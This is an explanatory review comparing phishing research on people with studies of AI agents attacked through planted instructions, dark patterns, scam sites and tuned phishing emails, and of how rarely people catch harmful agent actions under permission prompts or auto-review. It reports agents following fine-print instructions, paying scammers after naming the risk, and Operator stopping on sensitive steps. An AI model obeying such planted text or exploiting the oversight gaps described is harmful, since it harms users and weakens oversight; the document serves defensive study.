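In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to get a password or a payment. A phishing page usually has to get past software that blocks fraudulent sites and then convince a person, so researchers can test the same page on both. For twenty years, researchers have also recorded what people look at in these pages and emails. Those records are better evidence of what a reader would catch than a pixel formula or a perplexity score is.

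### Pages that had fooled a detector

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether pages altered to evade a detector still deceive people. They built a detector from 30,000 web pages, half of them phishing. It caught 98 percent of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 percent of genuine ones. They then altered phishing pages by adding a row of small images at the bottom, introducing typos, filling the password box with a readable "123456", or replacing the background with a picture, and kept versions that the detector missed. They also took 28 pages by real attackers from a set that had got past a security company's detector in 2022.

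The study had 470 participants, all in the United States. Each judged screenshots of 15 pages from 15 well-known brands, such as PayPal and Google, which gave 7,050 judgments. Everyone saw seven genuine pages. Half also saw eight ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw four pages altered in the laboratory and four by real attackers. Participants rated each page from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate" and wrote down what had influenced them.

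| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Answers that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | – |
| Typos | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Images at the bottom | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Readable password | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| New background | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Made by real attackers | 63% | – |

The people who saw ordinary phishing pages could tell them from genuine ones to some extent. They called only 14 percent of genuine pages phishing, so the 51 percent rate doesn't mean they were guessing. Most of their mistakes came from trusting pages too much.

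People recognised 62 percent of the altered pages overall. Of the four laboratory changes, only typos made pages easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers found no significant difference for the other three. The real attackers' pages were somewhat easier to recognise, but they came from only eight of the brands. Nobody knows for certain which of their features had fooled the commercial detector, so we can't attribute the difference to the attackers' evasion tricks.

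### Why a new background went unnoticed

Of the answers about pages with typos, 74 percent mentioned the typos. Fewer than 4 percent of the answers about pages with a new background mentioned the background, even though replacing a background changes far more pixels than misspelling a word. These percentages exclude the many participants who gave no usable reason. They also reflect only what people cited, so some participants may have seen the new background without finding it unusual.

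People probably notice a misspelling more easily than a changed background because they know how "Outlook" is spelled and don't need to see the original. A background could be almost anything, and the company might have redesigned its login page. Phishing victims see only the fake, whereas people in experiments on the just-noticeable difference can compare a picture with its original.

People also relied on text more than on images. Among 737 answers about pages that participants took for phishing, 38 percent mentioned the text, 23 percent the layout, 23 percent what the page asked the visitor to do, and 9 percent the images. People who thought a page was genuine gave vaguer reasons, and nearly half of their answers described only an impression, such as that the page looked like PayPal's.

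The position of a change may also matter. People recognised 58 percent of the pages as phishing when the row of images was visible without scrolling, but only 27 percent when seeing it required scrolling. Only the Bank of America and Dropbox pages were long enough to require scrolling, so those two fakes may have been more convincing for other reasons. The same background picture also fooled people more often on some pages than on others. People recognised 46 percent of the fakes where it blended in smoothly and 57 percent where objects stood out against it.

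People who said they visited a company's website sometimes or often were slightly worse at judging whether its pages were real, and Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. One participant, who had just been checking a Wells Fargo account, called a fake Wells Fargo page "legitimately legit".

### Testing on the machine and the person

Yuan and colleagues argue that a phishing page must fool a person as well as get past a detector, because the victim is a person. They want researchers to show altered pages to people and compare the results with those for unaltered phishing pages. If they had tested only the detector, the typos and the new background would have seemed equally useful to an attacker. Testing both detectors and people also helps defenders decide what to fix first, since a page that people spot at once does less harm than one that fools them too.

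Their figures also show why the human result shouldn't decide the matter alone. Let c be the chance that the detector blocks a page, and f the chance that a person who sees the page falls for it. Then

chance that the page works = (1 − c) × f

An ordinary phishing page gets past this detector 2 percent of the time and fools 49 percent of people, so it works about 1 percent of the time. A page with typos that has already evaded the detector fools 15 percent of people, so it works about 15 times as often, even though a panel would rate the ordinary page as far more convincing. The exact ratio depends on this detector, and an attacker facing a weaker one would gain less from the typos. An attacker who could change the background instead would do better, because that would fool about half of people.

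### Where people look

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) asked 22 people to pick out the fakes among 19 websites. The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's site, whose address had two v's in place of the w in "west". Twenty people took it for genuine, and only one noticed the double v. Several liked an animated bear on the page, and one reason they gave for trusting the site was that the bear would take a lot of effort to copy. Three people, including a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, said they trusted the site mainly because they thought its address was correct.

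Five participants looked only at the content of the pages and never at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores.

People also mistook real pages for fakes. 77 percent of participants rejected a real page from the broker E*Trade that was designed for mobile phones, had no graphics and used another company's web address. A panel scoring realism could therefore rate a polished fake above a plain but genuine page.

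Nine years later, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson ran a similar study with an eye tracker (*Why phishing still works*, 2015). Their 21 participants recognized 53 percent of the phishing sites. They spent 85 percent of their viewing time on the pages' content and only 6 percent on the parts of the browser that help to identify a site, such as the address bar and the padlock. Participants who spent more time looking at the browser's own controls and indicators tended to score higher.

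Two of the fakes copied sites of Carleton University, where the researchers worked, and used the address "cartelon.ca". Only three people noticed the misspelling, but at least eight judged each site fraudulent. Some objected to outdated content that was identical on the real site. Panel members who give a payload a low realism score may likewise be reacting to something harmless, and in that case an attacker who fixed the real flaw wouldn't raise the score.

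In both of these studies, people knew they were looking for fakes. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, did not tell their participants that some of the emails would be fake. They asked 115 students and university staff to imagine being temporary office workers handling email for a club's event. Participants had 15 minutes to deal with 20 or 30 emails. Four were phishing emails that the team had written with a language model, using information about the club that an attacker could have found online.

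| Phishing email | Share of people who fell for it |
|---|---|
| Request for credit card details | 30% |
| Shared Google document | 70% |
| University login | 82% |
| Attachment from an apparent contact | 88% |

Only one of the 115 avoided all four. Participants were far more wary of giving away a card number than a password, even though a stolen password can also do serious damage.

The researchers had usable eye-tracking data for 78 people. Those who looked at the sender's details in more of the phishing emails fell for fewer of them, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Looking at the sender may protect people, or people who are already suspicious may be more likely to check. Looking at a link's real address made no measurable difference. People hovered over a link to see its address before clicking in only two cases, and both times they reported the email. Other people saw the address only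 after clicking, when the browser showed something like "docs-google.online", which is easy to mistake for Google's own.

An earlier field experiment by much of the same team shows what happens when people don't have to go looking. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, worked with a large organisation on its regular phishing exercise. The organisation sent 12,639 email addresses a notice about messages on hold. All versions had the same sender and text, and only the display of the link differed. Among people recorded as opening the email, 5.4 percent clicked when they could see the strange address. When a button hid the address, 11.4 percent clicked, and when the words "Release held emails" hid it, 14.8 percent did. (The groups weren't perfectly random, because one email program displayed the button as plain linked text and the researchers reclassified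 its users.)

The device made a difference only when the link hid its address. When the address was visible, about 8 percent of both phone and computer users clicked. When the link showed words instead, 26.9 percent of phone users clicked, compared with 18.5 percent of computer users. Phone users have to long-press a link to see its real address, and few people know to do this.

In a pilot among IT staff, the team tried a more deceptive link that displayed the address of a familiar internal site but led elsewhere. Eleven of the 56 people who opened that version clicked, compared with 3 of 79 who saw the real address, so expertise evidently didn't make up for the misleading display.

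### Rating how hard an email is to spot

Many companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff to see who clicks. A high click rate could mean that the staff are careless or that the email was unusually convincing. NIST, the US standards institute, developed the Phish Scale to help tell these apart. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the official method.

To rate how hard a phishing email is to detect, a rater first counts the cues that could reveal it as phishing. NIST sorts these cues into errors, technical indicators, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics. The rater then judges "premise alignment", or how well the email's story fits the recipient's work, and uses a grid to combine the two into a difficulty rating.

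| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

A clumsy email about this month's payroll can therefore get the same rating as a flawless one about a conference outside the recipient's field.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Members of the company's security staff rated 19 emails, and each employee received one. The click rate was 7 percent for emails rated easy, 8.7 percent for medium and 15 percent for hard. Rozema and Davis call this the first large-scale validation of the scale.

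The ratings explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who clicked, but the scale can still be useful. A company that sent a hard email to 1,000 people could expect about 150 clicks, compared with about 70 for an easy one, and it would care about the extra 80. But the rating is little help in predicting whether a particular employee will click, since 85 percent of people don't click even on a hard email.

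The published scores raise a more serious doubt. The emails rated hard had between 14 and 18 cues, while the easy ones had between 13 and 17. Two of the seven hard emails listed had weak alignment, and four of the eight easy ones had strong alignment. An email with a spreadsheet attached was rated easy and one with a Word document was rated hard, although their scores for cues and alignment were identical, so the grid can't have produced these labels from these scores. Perhaps the raters relied on their sense of what colleagues would fall for. The experts' labels did predict clicks, but the study doesn't show that counting cues helped. With only 19 emails, a few tempting subjects, such as a performance review or a change to healthcare forms, could also account for much of the difference in clicks.

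Other field experiments suggest that the story in a phishing email matters a great deal. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one that sent phishing emails to 7,225 students. A threat about course registration got 37.3 percent of them to click, compared with 13.3 percent across all the emails. The same threat would presumably get few clicks at a bank. A rater who doesn't know the recipients can count typos but can't judge how well the story fits its audience.

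Versions of an email with the same difficulty rating can also have very different click rates. The held-messages email in the link experiment came from a template rated as moderately difficult, but its click rate was nearly three times as high with one way of displaying the link as with another.

Rozema and Davis point out that attackers can now use AI to write phishing emails without the traditional flaws, which raises doubt about whether the scale is still relevant. This affects the count of cues more than the judgment of alignment, because a well-written email can still be about something the recipient has no reason to expect.

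Teaching people the cues doesn't seem to help much either. In Rozema and Davis's study, 10.5 percent of trained employees clicked and 9.8 percent of untrained ones did, a difference that was not significant. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated campaigns to over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation and also found that training had limited value (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

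### What a warning does to the results

Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about detecting phishing websites because they wanted to estimate how well people can do at their best. They cite earlier research in which people who had been strongly prompted to look for phishing detected more of it. Alsharnouby and colleagues also call their 53 percent an upper bound, and Dhamija and colleagues expected people to do worse without a warning.

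A warning changes what people pay attention to. Someone tracking a parcel is thinking about the parcel and may never consider whether the page is real, while someone asked only to judge the page will search it for anything odd.

The eye-tracking study by Zhuo and colleagues allows a partial comparison of the same people before and after they were told about the phishing. Participants first worked through an inbox with no mention of phishing, and most fell for at least two of the four emails. The researchers then revealed the trick, handed out paper copies and asked people to circle anything suspicious. People failed to find a cue in only 25 of 408 cases. This exaggerates the effect of a warning, because they now knew that every email was fraudulent and only had to say why. But it does show that the emails contained cues that most people could recognise when they looked.

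Laboratory studies also contain far more phishing than ordinary life does. More than half of the pages in Yuan and colleagues' study were fakes. Participants caught 51 percent of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 14 percent of genuine ones. If people stayed that suspicious when only 1 page in 200 was a fake, they would flag about 28 genuine pages in every 200, or roughly 55 for each fake they caught. Nobody could work like that for long, so people would soon become less suspicious and miss more of the fakes.

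A laboratory can make people do worse by limiting what they can check. Yuan and colleagues' participants saw only screenshots, with no web address, and couldn't click on anything. In Alsharnouby and colleagues' study, three people used a search engine to find the real site and compare it, and they averaged 22.3 correct answers out of 24. A careful person at home could do the same. So the laboratory figures are upper bounds on what people catch with the same information, though the few who check elsewhere may do better. There is little reason to think many people check, given how rarely anyone hovered over a link.

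MobileProbe's raters fall somewhere between warned and unwarned participants, since they didn't know about the attacks but had a particular message to judge.

### The person as target and the person as guard

Phishing targets people, and automated detectors help protect them. When the target is an AI agent, a person can at most do the detector's job, and may never see the page.

An attacker phishing a person mostly needs her not to notice the fake, so a study of what people notice comes close to measuring whether the attack works. Yuan and colleagues are therefore right to insist on testing phishing pages on people. But if the target is an AI agent and a person only screens what it receives, her failure to notice just lets the payload reach the agent, which may still not act on it.

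A person guarding an agent also has to do more to stop an attack than a person who is the target. Someone who finds a phishing email odd can stay safe by ignoring it, but an agent that later reads the same inbox can still come across it. In Rozema and Davis's study, 10.4 percent of employees clicked on the email and 9.6 percent reported it, so about 80 percent or more did neither. As phishing targets, those people count as having avoided the attack. Some of them may have deleted the email, but an agent could have read any copy left in an inbox.

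The chance r that a person removes a payload before the agent reads it is therefore a product:

r = chance that she sees it × chance that she finds it suspicious × chance that she then removes it

Suppose the choir secretary opens the garden newsletter before her agent does one morning in ten. She finds it suspicious 85 percent of the time, which is how often warned participants recognised pages with typos, and deletes it in half of those cases. Then r is 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 4 percent, and the attack's success rate falls from 60 percent to a little over 57 percent. If the newsletter had been meant to deceive the secretary herself, most attempts would have failed because she would have found 85 percent of them suspicious.

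The findings about attention should still apply to guards, who have the same eyesight and habits as targets. A guard will probably spend most of her time on the main content of a page, overlook content she has to scroll down to see, and miss a wrong address unless the screen displays it prominently. Strange wording, such as the newsletter's order to email assistants, should catch her attention more than strange graphics. This is a guess because none of these studies showed people instructions meant for an agent.

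People supervising an agent may well spot phishing less often than people who are targeted directly. Someone about to enter a password has some reason to check the page, but someone who has handed her inbox to an agent did so partly to avoid reading it. The studies above can't show how well people supervise an agent while it works, because none of their participants had one.

In some attacks, such as the planted bug report on GitHub and the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted into Claude Code, the attacker has to deceive a person who could also stop the attack. Phishing research, including its lesson about warnings, applies almost directly to these cases. To find out whether developers would accept the bug report, a tester could mix it in with ordinary ones, as Zhuo and colleagues did with their emails, and count how many developers hand it to the agent. That would be a better test than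 asking a panel how genuine the report looks.

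## Whether people and agents fall for the same things

If the same tricks fooled people and agents, researchers could show attacks to a panel of people and skip the agent runs. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by giving 39 people and six agents the same tasks on the same rigged pages.

### Six attacks on 39 tasks

The researchers chose 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as looking up a flight on an airline's site, and altered the page for each task in six ways to make 234 pages. In the fine-print attack, a long privacy policy pops up containing an instruction to visit another site and enter personal details. Other pages have a form field the task doesn't need (for a credit score, say), a phishing link, or a link that freezes the page for two seconds at each click. The remaining two attacks push a paid VIP membership, either by switching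 it on in advance or by using emotional language to get the visitor to switch it on.

Every agent worked through all 234 pages. Each person did six tasks, one for each attack, so only one person saw each page. People did the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent. They acted as a fictional John Davis, whose personal details the agents also had. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

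| Attack | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fine print | 89.74% | 66.67% | 74.36% | 17.95% |
| Needless request for private details | 74.36% | 23.08% | 76.92% | 7.69% |
| Phishing link | 38.46% | 38.46% | 38.46% | 0% |
| Membership on by default | 76.92% | 97.44% | 87.18% | 74.36% |
| Emotional pressure to subscribe | 69.23% | 2.56% | 2.56% | 0% |
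| Link that freezes the page | 10.26% | 12.82% | 17.95% | 0% |

OpenAI's Operator looks much safer than the other agents, but it finished only 26 to 51 percent of its tasks because it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met sensitive information. The people finished every task. The rates at which people fell for the attacks may be too high, since giving away John Davis's credit score had no consequences for them, although the researchers had asked them to protect his details as they would their own. The agents date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are a poor guide to how current products would do.

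### Ranking the attacks

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If there are n attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

| Attack | Rank for people | Rank for GPT-4o | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine print | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Default membership | 2 | 1 | 1 |
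| Private details | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Emotional pressure | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Phishing link | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Freezing link | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. Claude's ranking gives the same figure.

That would be fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to use people as a stand-in for agents, but the paper's table and text give different figures for people. According to the table, 30 of the 39 people kept the default membership and 27 gave in to the emotional pressure. The text gives rates of 35.90 and 66.67 percent, which would be 14 and 26 people, and the paper's claim that people are warier of defaults than agents are is based on these rates. With the text's figures, the default membership drops from second to fifth in the people's ranking, the squared differences add up to 32, and ρ falls to about 0.09.

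A shorter conference version of *The Obvious Invisible Threat* repeats the table and leaves out the conflicting figures. That makes the table more likely to be right, but the short version doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Even a correlation of 0.66 would be weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of six items agree at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. Removing only the emotional pressure would raise it to 0.8.

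### The switch that agents leave alone

Emotional pressure produced the widest gap between people and agents. This gap seems to reflect how the attacks were scored rather than any immunity to guilt and flattery among agents. The default attack succeeded if the membership was still on when the form was submitted, and the pressure attack succeeded only if somebody switched it on. An agent that fills in the required fields and never touches a switch will fail nearly every default test and pass nearly every pressure test. GPT-4o failed 38 of 39 default tests and passed 38 of 39 pressure tests.

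A better test of persuasion would force the agent to choose. *SusBench* (2025) did this on live shopping and service websites, where its researchers planted dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interest. One planted box offered news alerts, and the only way to decline was to click a button saying that the world's changes had nothing to do with the user. When both had to answer, people resisted offers of this kind about as well as the agents did. People declined them 85.3 percent of the time, and the five agents between 82.9 and 97.1 percent of the time.

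### Why the fine print worked

Chen and colleagues argue that the fine-print attack succeeded because it was plausible. The policy includes a reason for collecting the data, such as identity verification, whereas the extra form field and the phishing link come with none. If this explanation is right, human ratings of plausibility should help predict whether such attacks succeed.

But the researchers didn't put an implausible instruction in the same policy for comparison. The pop-up's position, its length or the way it interrupts the task might matter as much as the excuse. Claude fell for the unexplained form field slightly more often than for the fine print. And an attack doesn't have to be plausible to work, since the agents Zhang and colleagues tested clicked on crude pop-ups that an experienced user would ignore.

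People and agents may have failed for different reasons. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy. Chen and colleagues think people skip legal text out of habit, while agents read all of it and give a buried clause the same weight as a headline. If so, printing the clause in large red letters might protect people but not agents. A panel asked to read the clause would probably call it suspicious, even though nearly everyone accepted the policy, so people can fall for an attack without finding it realistic.

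The explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't record what anybody read, and skipping the text doesn't fully explain the result. The attack counted as successful only if a person accepted the policy and then entered sensitive details that the task didn't call for, as 35 of the 39 did. Somebody who skipped the text wouldn't know to enter those details unless the page also asked for them directly.

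Other evidence supports the part about people. In interviews after the *SusBench* tasks, participants said they barely glanced at pop-ups and dismissed them by reflex. The part about agents is less certain. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), another test of dark patterns, reproduces the reasoning of an agent that had been told to look out for manipulative designs. When it reached the terms and conditions, the agent wrote "Of course, nobody reads these, but I'll humor them", and clicked a button marked "TLDR: ACCEPT".

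The software that shows an agent a page also affects what the agent notices. *SusBench* ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with two different tools. Anthropic's tool gave it only a screenshot. Browser Use, an open-source framework, also gave it a list of the page's elements and drew boxes around them.

| Avoided the trick | People | Claude, screenshot only | Claude, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
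| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5% | 93.1% |
| Advertisement disguised as a button | 60.0% | 83.9% | 46.7% |

The researchers looked through the recordings for reasons. The pop-ups often had a close button that was hard to see, but Browser Use listed it with everything else. On some disguised advertisements, Browser Use's box enclosed the button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. Each figure comes from only about 30 attempts, and no difference between any two agents, or between an agent and people, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If the pattern is real, though, no human rating of a page could predict how Claude would respond to it, because Claude's response depends on the framework.

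This also bears on the fine print. All the agents in that study except Operator ran on Browser Use. Chen and colleagues describe them as working from screenshots, but the *SusBench* researchers inspected the framework's code and found that it gives them page elements too. In a list of page elements, fine print is no smaller than the other text.

### Two dark-pattern studies that disagree

*DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* both gave people and agents the same dark patterns without telling the people about them, and both tested GPT-5. *DECEPTICON* recruited 200 people online and used 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. *SusBench* had 29 people, mostly young and well educated, who each did 10 to 20 tasks in a meeting room. The table uses the generated tasks for *DECEPTICON*, and the last row is calculated from the success rates for each type of pattern.

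| | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* |
|---|---|---|
| People who fell for the pattern, all types | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5, all types | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| People, fake social proof | 17.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, fake social proof | 88.6% | 6.7% |
| Rank correlation between people and GPT-5 | −0.20 (six types) | 0.83 (nine types) |

Fake social proof means invented signs of popularity, such as a false count of people viewing a product. In *DECEPTICON* it was the least effective pattern on people and the second most effective on GPT-5. In *SusBench* it hardly worked on either.

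The difference may come from how the pattern relates to the task. In the *SusBench* example, the claim of popularity appears with a free trial the user never requested and a "No, thanks" button, so an agent that sticks to its task will decline. *DECEPTICON* includes tasks that leave the choice open, such as buying the best air fryer, where an agent can mistake a sales claim for information. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up urging it to buy one air fryer before it was gone, but later reasoned that the promotion might indicate a worthwhile product and bought it. With a smaller reasoning budget, the same model had dismissed the pop-up as marketing. This explanation is a guess, and the difference may also come from the frameworks, since the two studies ran GPT-5 in different ones.

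Whatever the cause, people did about equally badly in both studies while GPT-5's failure rate more than doubled, so nobody could have predicted the increase from the human results alone.

*SusBench* also shows that believability is a poor predictor of whether a deceptive pattern works. Of its 29 participants, 25 believed that the planted patterns came from the websites themselves. Yet people avoided one type every time, but avoided patterns that hid extra fees behind a link only 17.6 percent of the time.

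### Scams and phishing emails in 2026

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on scams written for people, but did not have people do the same tasks for comparison. The study rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, and sent the models there on ordinary errands. GPT-5.6 Luna took the harmful final step least often, 11 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash most often, 35 percent of the time.

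The agents made payments in 28 percent of the scams designed to get one, but gave up credentials, card details or wallet access in only 2 percent of the scams designed to get those. People seem to have different weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues' participants guarded card numbers much more closely than passwords. The materials and stakes differed, so the comparison is loose.

Wu and colleagues also removed the fake reviews, trust seals and team pages that scammers use to reassure visitors. If these features worked on agents, removing them should have reduced deception, but it rose by 5 points, a change too small to be conclusive. By contrast, participants in a study by Dhamija and colleagues trusted a fake bank site partly because of its animated bear.

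A careful person seems unlikely to make some of the agents' mistakes. One agent noted that a site was charging 200 roubles to release a withdrawal of 100 roubles, and paid. In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk before going ahead, and it usually justified this by citing the user's request. When the researchers asked the same models whether each site was a scam, they recognised 97 percent of the sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. A model's judgement of whether a page is a scam is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will act there, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace human ratings with a model's.

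In other ways the agents behaved much like people. They were deceived 24 points less often when the user's request included a one-sentence warning. Hiding the web address made little difference. The agents visited an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived. Two models were allowed to consult other websites but never did so in 100 runs.

Phishing emails test more directly whether attacks written for people also work on agents. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, and the agents handled every one safely. Several of those collections are nearly twenty years old, and their emails may have been in the models' training data. The researchers then had a model write new emails and revise its own writing instructions based on how each agent responded. Four of the six agents missed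 many of these emails, and some handed over what the sender wanted. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email, including those tuned against it.

The successful emails tended to pose as the next step in existing work. In one, a colleague thanks the recipient for a project update, mentions Thursday's meeting, and asks for an access token to finish the setup. Friendly continuity like this would probably work on people too. Urgency would normally also work on people, as the threat about course registration did on students, but agents caught urgent emails more often. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appearance of continuing work with authority and urgency, the share of emails caught rose from 25 to 100 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 67 to 100 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The batches were small, apparently about a dozen phishing emails each, but a change as large as GPT-5.4's is unlikely to be luck.

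Comparisons between separate studies can mislead. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of roughly 9 to 20 percent in phishing simulations with a rate above 97 percent for email agents. But the agents' rate comes from settings chosen to make them fail, and the people received different emails.

### Realism scores for attacks that failed

None of these studies asked people to rate each attack's realism and then compared the ratings with the agents' behaviour. Jin and colleagues collected ratings for MobileProbe, but only for payloads that had worked. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *MIRAGE*, because they also scored attacks that failed.

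Researchers planted text in screenshots of ten phone apps, in places where users can write, such as reviews and comments. Each of the 1,111 altered screenshots was designed to make an agent take one wrong action, and the five models tested took that action 23 to 30 percent of the time. For a sample of 200 screenshots, the researchers compared a realism score with the share of the five models that the attack fooled, and found a rank correlation of −0.03. The average realism score was 4.29 out of 5 both for attacks that fooled at least three models and for attacks that fooled at most one.

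Guo and colleagues conclude that filtering by visual quality can't reliably stop such attacks, but their data are too weak to show that realism makes no difference in general. A language model scored the realism of the attacks, and its ranking agreed only slightly with human raters' rankings (0.29). The human raters hardly agreed with one another either (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also already discarded or redone unconvincing screenshots. If nearly every remaining attack looks good, realism varies little, and even a real effect would be hard to see.

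Differences between the attackers' goals may also have hidden the effect of realism. Success rates differed by about 82 percentage points between goals, with requests to wait or to tap a link among the most successful and requests to press "back" among the least. A realistic attempt at a hard goal would fail and a sloppy attempt at an easy one would succeed, which weakens the correlation between realism and success.

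Two other comparisons in *MIRAGE* give conflicting evidence on whether attacks that look more realistic to people work better on agents. Human raters gave its screenshots 3.02 out of 5 for realism and those from AgentHazard, an earlier attack, 2.52, yet AgentHazard succeeded 5 to 21 points more often on the three apps the two sets shared. But when Guo and colleagues replaced their tailored text with a fixed template for each goal, realism fell by 0.15 and success by 12 to 14 points. The tailored text may have helped by giving the agent a better reason to act rather than by making the screen look more genuine.

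To separate these effects, researchers would need to hold the goal fixed, write versions of the attack ranging from absurd to flawless, keep all of them, and have people rate the same screens that the agents see. Raters would also need to agree much more than they did in *MIRAGE*, because scores that vary this much between raters can't predict anything well.

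## Whether a person is watching and would catch the attack

A planted instruction can take over an agent and still fail because somebody stops the agent in time. How well an attack hides therefore matters only as far as somebody looks. We can split d, the chance that the user notices in time, into two parts:

d = w × c

Let w be the chance that a person sees the harmful action in time to stop it, and c the chance that a person who sees it in time does stop it. AI companies publish usage figures that bear on w. To measure c, researchers have to run an experiment where they plant a harmful action and count how many people stop it.

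### How often people look

Claude Code long asked its users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025.

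By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

People now see even fewer individual actions, because software does much of the approving. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7, and only 3 ended with a question to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default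 for most individual and team users of Claude Code.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. The share was 87 percent on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. A person may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

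### What an approval rate leaves out

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, and it provides almost no information about c. If 1 prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and nothing else will approve 99.9 percent, and someone who approves everything without reading it will approve 100 percent.

Anthropic measured c by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

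The company was arguing for replacing these prompts with its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, so developers at work may do better. Habit probably explains some of the decline over a session, but people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest.

Still, the two figures together roughly show how much the prompts protected people. If a quarter of sessions start with the checks off, w is at most about 0.75. If users are as careful as the testers, d is at most 0.75 × 0.136, or about 0.10, so the prompts stop at most about one dangerous command in ten.

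Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight gets worse with time, because long use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill it requires. A company can therefore have a person in the loop but still have very little oversight.

An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but not that they would recognise an attack. The most common reason people interrupted Claude was to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Suspicion of an attack isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. A person who stops an agent for being slow might not recognise one that is leaking data.

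Both rates also miss the checking people do at other times. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. A developer who approves every prompt may still read all the code before publishing it and catch a planted flaw.

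Most of these figures come from programmers, who can at least read a command. The figures are a poor guide to how the choir secretary would respond if her email agent started asking her for permission.

### Sixteen dark patterns, with and without a supervisor

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested supervision in settings other than programming. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video sites. Each site had one dark pattern and one task, such as buying paper towels or subscribing to a creator.

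In the first phase, six agents ran the errands alone. Four were models run through the Browser Use framework (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and two were ready-made products (OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use). The researchers recorded whether each agent avoided the trick and read its stated reasons to see whether it had recognised the trick.

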